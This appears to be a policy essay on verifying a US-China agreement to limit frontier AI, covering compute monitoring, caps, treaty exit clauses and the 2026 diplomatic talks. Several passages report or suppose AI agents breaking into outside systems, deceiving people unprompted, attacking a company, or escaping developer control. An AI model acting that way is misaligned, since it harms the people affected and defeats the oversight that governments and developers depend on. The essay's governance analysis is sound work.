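Some proposals would use the chips themselves to check compliance. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from ordinary use, so that owners could run more kinds of work with fewer inspections. Until engineers develop these mechanisms, inspectors would need continued physical access.

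Others would attach separate devices, called taps, to the cables. Cankaya, in *Research Note* (2026), finds that taps between a data centre and the outside world are probably practical, because relatively little data flows there. They would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Far more data flows between the chips inside, so taps there would probably have to be phased in.

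A tap could protect secrets by recording only fingerprints of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the tap compute a *hash* of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a moment and demand the original data, which the operator would send to a secure facility. The facility would check the data against the hash without showing it to the auditor. An operator who had lied about the data could not make it match. As in a tax audit, inspectors would check only a sample, and operators would not know in advance which part.

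None of these devices can detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to the forbidden work, few enough for investigators to interview many of them. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and spy on each other. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar techniques in permitted training runs, which would suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.

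Whistleblowers are probably the weakest of these checks where they matter most, in secret military projects. An engineer who exposed one would risk prison in either country and perhaps worse in China.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellites, power use | Where large groups of chips are | In use for other purposes |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay put | Could start immediately |
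| Location checks on the chip | Whether a chip has moved | Needs development |
| Taps at the data centre's edge | What data goes in and out | Probably practical, not yet in routine use |
| Taps between chips | What the chips are working on | Needs development |
| Training detectors on the chip | Whether a chip is training a model | Needs development |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Hidden sites and banned research | Available, but unreliable |

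Sources disagree about how soon the missing verification tools could be ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), cites Plan A's own assessment that many essential systems don't exist and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring is late or hasn't begun. Both could be right if the one or two years are counted from when the work is funded. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support such tools. Cost is not a major obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview puts the cost of the first equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

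*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that research now would also make a later agreement easier to accept, because better verification tools reveal fewer secrets. The report finds workable ways to check several kinds of agreement. It is more pessimistic about AI inside mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules face severe political difficulties.

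### Who else could watch

Equipment that reveals a secret training run might also reveal what people ask their AI systems. Plan A tries to expose the training runs without exposing the questions. In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, some data centres do research and others only run approved models for customers. The public could see almost everything in the research centres, including code and experiments. The main exceptions would be the model weights and much of the training data.

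To prevent theft of the model weights, each research site would send out no more than about one megabyte of data a second. A thief who used the whole connection could still copy a one-terabyte model in 12 days, so the plan also relies on models being much larger than that and on a public record of all the data sent out.

Customers would have less privacy than the separation suggests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide could run models under a firm promise to keep no record of users' requests. The cap on computing without that promise is a million times higher. If most of the economy ran on AI, officials with access to those records could watch nearly everything. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that a race would leave people even more exposed. The first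 point is stronger because a treaty could include a larger private share from the start, while the comparison with a race does not give people living under the treaty any more privacy.

MIRI's draft treaty raises similar fears because it would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence.

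### What a fixed cap allows after two years

A limit on training operations gets weaker every year that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth. After two years at that faster rate, a developer could use 10^24 operations to reach a capability that would have required 36 times as many when the treaty began.

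| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| What 10^24 operations are worth after two years, in today's terms | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Cap needed after two years to hold capability still | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Chips that could then do the work of today's 16 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Time until the cap allows today's equivalent of 10^26 operations | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

At the faster rate, the cap would after two years allow a model as capable as one trained today with nine times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The chip limit would weaken even more. To restrict capability as tightly as before, inspectors would have to monitor anyone who owned the equivalent of half an H100.

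In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If one of those models took 5 × 10^25 operations, and the compute needed to match it fell sixfold a year, a fixed cap of 10^24 would allow an equivalent model after about 2.2 years. According to Kaplan, public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on outside estimates to police a threshold and would need the developer's records or their own instruments.

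These rates come from years in which companies ran enormous experiments, many of which a treaty would stop. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Progress under a cap might therefore be much slower than sixfold. It could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that it would fall below any cap.

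MIRI's proposed treaty would ban the research and lower the cap when necessary, but its voting rules make lowering the cap too hard. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. Because the cap has to fall every year to stay equally strict, it would in effect loosen whenever either country refused. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require a joint decision to stop it.

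Plan A relies less on a fixed number. Its governments limit capabilities directly and let most of the progress come from extra chips instead of better algorithms. Companies also have much less reason to look for better algorithms if they must publish them at once. *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that publication would help a secret project, and compares publication with two more secretive arrangements. In one, researchers work inside a guarded site and auditors publish edited reports. In the other, researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside.

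| | Algorithmic progress that leaks | All progress a secret project could use | Safety information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Edited reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Nobody leaves | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The second and last columns come from *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The second column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, and that the half from compute leaks only if someone steals the weights. With full publication, for instance, 67% of one half and 10% of the other add up to about 38%. The figures are guesses, and the AI Futures Project says it isn't expert in security. It still prefers publication because it worries more about uninformed governments making bad rules than about secret projects.

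The commenter who started the discussion of restrictions on research wanted the opposite, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else. Each could then run it without the other knowing, and the treaty would depend on trust again. Secrecy would slow the rest of the world but do little to reassure the two governments about each other. It might still be worthwhile as a way to gain time, which was all the first commenter hoped for.

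A cap works best as a temporary measure that gains a few years. It can stay effective for longer only if the treaty also slows progress in algorithms, and governments have much less experience of doing that without damaging science they want to keep.

### What members get and what outsiders lose

States are more likely to accept limits if they get something in return. MIRI's draft treaty mainly offers them protection from a catastrophe, along with continued use of existing AI. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, even for harmless work. This copies the old nuclear bargain, in which states got civilian technology in return for accepting inspections.

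Plan A promises much more. In its economic model, output roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and other countries would get data centres on their territory, use of the models and part of the wealth. If growth fell far short of that, there would be much less to share, and countries that had given up their own AI plans would feel cheated.

The designs also differ on how much countries outside the treaty matter. Astral Codex Ten calls the offer to other countries "a nice gesture", since none of them could do much with AI on their own. Scher and colleagues think that a pact between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Their plan would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, then use sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. The draft calls this last step "Protective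 Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and military action against AI hardware. These carry the same dangers as plans for deterrence.

Friedman objects that some third countries are too important for this treatment. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories depend on, and Taiwan makes the chips. They could demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits before enforcing other countries' rules. He is right about their leverage, but it also gives them a reason to join early, while their help is worth the most.

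### When the agreement should end

In July 2026, Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined how such a treaty might end, looking at eight earlier agreements that included the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None sets out a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved and end the agreement. Most deal only with a member that wants to leave before its purpose is achieved. Treaty law doesn't fill this gap well, because a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally doesn't allow it.

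*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* judges possible conditions by four standards. Above all, a condition should track the real danger. It should also leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to confirm, and have worked before. These standards can conflict. A five-year time limit is easy to confirm, but AI may not be safe by then. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would also spend the last year preparing to race.

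A council of experts could track the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. The council might care most about extinction while one member worried about unemployment. Finke considers giving it narrower questions, such as a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first, like mathematicians' lists of famous open problems. A list is easier to check, but companies with billions at stake would try to satisfy the wording of each problem, and might do so without making their systems safe.

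Finke's compromise, described at the start, is a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions, with a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances. The recommended notice period is four months. If a country outside the treaty bought enough chips to match the members and started to build, it could be ready in about that time, so members would need to be free of the treaty by then. Among 86 international agreements, 28% have notice periods of four months or less.

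Scher and colleagues would make members wait for much stronger evidence. Their suggested conditions include years of success on alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and a single supervised project to take the next step. Plan A also allows its pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved, although it aims to finish before the deal weakens.

The fixed period is easier for governments to agree to, but the open-ended halt is safer if alignment turns out to be hard. A treaty could combine them by keeping the limits in force after each review unless both powers agree to relax them, while preserving the right to withdraw. A government that wanted to race would then have to withdraw publicly, which is harder than letting a deadline pass.

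### Who keeps the lead

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that good inspections can show that a rival is keeping its promises but can't make those promises attractive. The two governments would still have to settle who stays ahead, who sets the ceiling, who may enter sites with military links and how to divide the gains. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as a form of containment, even with inspections.

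Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo argues that the United States, as the leader, has more to fear from its own AI than it ever had from its own nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons rarely go off by accident and no president could use them to take over the country, whereas superintelligence might turn on its makers or let a few of them rule everyone else.

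Kokotajlo's argument works only for a government that shares his fears. Take the earlier example in which winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, and suppose Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, so the agreement is worth 0.85. The race is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Washington therefore prefers the agreement only if it puts the risk from racing above about 29%. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control is more likely than not in a race, so he would choose the agreement. An administration that calls the dangers imaginary would refuse it. Beijing, with a 20% chance of winning, would accept whatever the risk from racing, as long as the agreement itself still looked safe.

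Beijing may not think its chances are that low. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China already leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and doubts that an American lead of about eight months in AI would persuade it to accept such intrusive inspections. The scenario's author conceded that this would give China less reason to sign but replied that it would give America more, since whoever is falling behind wants a deal more. That is true, but it also means that any shift in the odds makes one of the two governments less interested in a deal.

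The same critic complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In its story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The author replied that the deal would still be better than the present situation and that anyone with a better procedure should propose it. MIRI's draft requires both powers to agree to any change. This gives each side a veto, which settles a dispute only by leaving things as they are, so it helps little when someone invents something the treaty doesn't mention.

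Plan A tries to settle what happens to the balance of computing power if the deal fails. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. Each country could destroy its own data centres before the other seized them, and according to Forethought, American chips would also stop unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. Both countries would keep smaller reserves of chips in proportion to what they had before the deal. The United States could regain its advantage in chips this way, but not its advantage in knowledge, because Chinese developers would have spent years reading published American research.

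Friedman thinks that putting so much wealth within a rival's reach would invite seizure or a panicked response to a false alarm. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but with AI a government might have to act on the word of experts who disagreed about whether a dangerous advance was under way. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could also gain by shutting down both countries' chips. Mongolia and Canada might object too. This is the least convincing part of Plan A, and freezing the number of chips at the start would remove much of the need for it.

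Friedman would begin with smaller exchanges, such as advance notice of large projects, limited access to declared civilian data centres and partial relief from export controls. Scher and colleagues propose a similar staged start, though Friedman treats the kind of agreement they want to reach as distant. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since slowing American developers also slows the Chinese developers who learn from them. Export relief would give Beijing a reason to accept. Washington could release chips in instalments, each after China had opened another site to inspectors, and stop if the inspections stopped. It couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered.

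## What states have agreed while competing

Since 2023 states have mostly signed declarations, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a way to warn each other about accidents. Every agreement that includes both countries is voluntary. The one binding treaty does not include China or cover military AI. No government has yet traded chips for inspections or let a rival check any of its frontier AI.

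| Agreement | Who joined | What they promised | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together and keep meeting | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European states, the EU, the US and a few others | To keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Yes, once a state ratifies it | Members report on themselves |
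| Lima statement, 2024 | The US and China | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | No | Nobody |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | UN members | Scientific reports and a yearly discussion | No | Nothing to check |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | To exchange views and warn each other of incidents | No | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No | Outside testers, in some cases |

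### Declarations before 2026

At the Bletchley summit in Britain, governments agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and left each country to decide what to do about it. The summit's main achievement was that China signed the agreement. The Council of Europe convention is a binding treaty, but it exempts national defence, so a government that ratified it could still build superintelligence in a military laboratory.

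Presidents Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima in November 2024. As of mid-2026, it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It required little of either country, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also doesn't specify how far AI may advise the person who decides whether to launch. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests instead examining those systems step by step to find where AI is dangerous, and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle too.

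The two governments had also held official AI talks in Geneva that May, which went badly. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to past climate talks, which were partly a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks lapsed when Trump took office. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) notes that by September 2026 the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

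In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do. One suggested red line would forbid systems that copy themselves without human permission. With less than a month left, governments don't appear to have agreed on any such list.

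The United Nations has made more progress on studying AI than on setting rules for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can describe dangers but can't tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside its remit. Its reports could still help the United States and China agree on how large the danger is.

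### The September calls for a slower pace

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents made by American companies repeatedly got into outside systems or deceived people without being told to. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei, Altman and Musk then called for a slowdown.

The American and Chinese governments each treated restraint on AI as a trick that would benefit the other. Trump called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help America, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These reactions seem like a bad sign for a joint slowdown, though both governments were responding to American executives and not to an offer from each other.

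The executives took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

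Other speakers worried about who would benefit from such rules. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards stopped his staff from using closed American models to defend it. They used an open Chinese model instead.

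In public, the American government did not change its position. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the 24th, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. On the weekend before the summit, Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held private talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting their first dialogue on AI.

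Bessent and He also handle the trade talks. They are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, so the two presidents are more likely to act on what Bessent and He agree. But this also means that the same people negotiate AI safety, tariffs and chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Either side could therefore be tempted to hold back on safety to gain something in trade.

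### The September deal in two official texts

The American and Chinese governments each published an account of what they had agreed, and the two accounts differ slightly. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and ChinaTechNews quotes both.

| | The White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
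| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence" after the White House reported an agreement to replace the term. The term hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with any promise that only one government reports. Both governments reported the dialogue and the channel, so these are the most solid results of the summit.

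The U.S.-China arrangements still lack detail. Neither government has explained publicly what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear what each would have to tell the other. By mid-November, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

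These details determine whether the channel is useful. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and disrupts a Chinese power company. As Xiao Qian argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. An American official could call Beijing and say it was an accident, but an official who had ordered the attack would say the same. The call would reassure Beijing only if the Americans handed over evidence, such as the agent's records, and those might reveal how an unreleased model works. The channel will therefore work best for incidents the other side has already noticed, because staying silent about them would look worse than giving an awkward explanation.

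The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China wants something close to global governance. Its Foreign Ministry said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China may prefer the UN partly because it would have more support there than in talks with the United States alone, but its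 official position still calls for more rules than the United States will consider.

### Whether the November dialogue met

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue between the US and China. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow development.

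Washington may count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the November exchange, which is how The Korea Times read the White House's wording in September. But Chinese sources described something more like a working session. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). They said time had been short at the September talks, so the two countries planned to work on specifics in November. The article expressed hope that the two governments would define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

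The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe nothing like that. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US and China should discuss next on AI", 2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, and a short delay would mean little, but agreeing on definitions takes a long time. Tsinghua and Brookings have brought together experts from both countries for 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and have published three reports on terminology alone.

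### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met on 19 November during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they hadn't gone into how to define superintelligence.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

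Neither the United States nor China has explained how their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It could require humans to take part in every military decision, which would rule out a drone choosing its own targets. It could also require them only to approve major operations, in which case a commander could order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

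China hasn't clearly confirmed the military promise either. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it "under human control", but doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, and so did several speakers at the Security Council. The phrase is easy to agree to because nobody has said what it rules out. Until Beijing publishes its own version, the promise is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

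### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

France gathered a smaller group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

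The companies' signatures are the useful part, because OpenAI and Anthropic could start sharing alerts immediately without waiting for the US government. But a signatory can stop at any time, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets it decide when outsiders may test its models.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His deadline is about eleven months later than the one in the red lines call. Guterres can't enforce it, and Trump and Kratsios have rejected independent oversight. Smaller countries could still draft a framework without the United States, but the country leading frontier AI development would then be outside it.

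### First steps or gestures

An optimist would say that serious agreements begin this way. The United States and China went from no official talks to an agreed incident channel in about four months, under an American president who dismisses the danger. They also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thinks working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could help stability outlast the leaders' friendship. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later.

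The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban relied on detecting tests from a distance, which has no equivalent for AI training.

A sceptic would point out that the two countries kept competing in the same weeks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, because China wants to build its own. Neither country has delayed a model, opened a data centre to inspection or given up a weapon because of anything it agreed with the other.

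The sceptic is right about restraint, but the talks may still be sincere. Governments that meant to negotiate a treaty would probably start the same way, because they don't yet have the tools to verify anything stronger. A promise that demands little is therefore poor evidence of what a government intends. Suppose someone thinks a government is equally likely to be working seriously towards a treaty or to want only to look responsible. If they guess that a serious government would agree to an incident channel 95% of the time, and the other kind 80% of the time, learning that it agreed should raise their confidence that it is serious only from 50% to 54%.

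So far, the two powers have shown that they will talk about AI while they compete, and that they want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. This is useful even if it leads to nothing more. But there is still almost no evidence about whether either would hold back a system it wanted to build.

### The next tests

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a weak joint declaration would be no surprise. It would be more telling if the two leaders put the military promise in writing, in matching words, or named the officials who will run the incident channel. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which will strengthen the optimists' case if it includes dates and tasks for AI, but not if it only repeats that humans should stay in control.

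A published definition of an incident would matter more than another summit. It should set a deadline for reports and cover events inside laboratories as well as damage abroad. A government that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to accept such terms, because it could be caught breaking them. Joint work on testing models before release would be even stronger evidence that governments wanted more than publicity, particularly if each side let the other see some of its results.

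The next serious accident will be the best test of whether a government is serious about a treaty. If an American or Chinese system escapes its developers' control, its government could warn the other before the news gets out, though it would have to admit a failure and might reveal a new capability. If a government serious about a treaty would give that warning half the time, and one only making gestures would give it 5% of the time, a single honest warning would raise the probability that a government is serious from 50% to 91%. Outsiders might not hear about a warning for years, but they would hear sooner about a failure to warn, for example if Beijing learned from a newspaper that an American AI agent had been inside a Chinese network for weeks.
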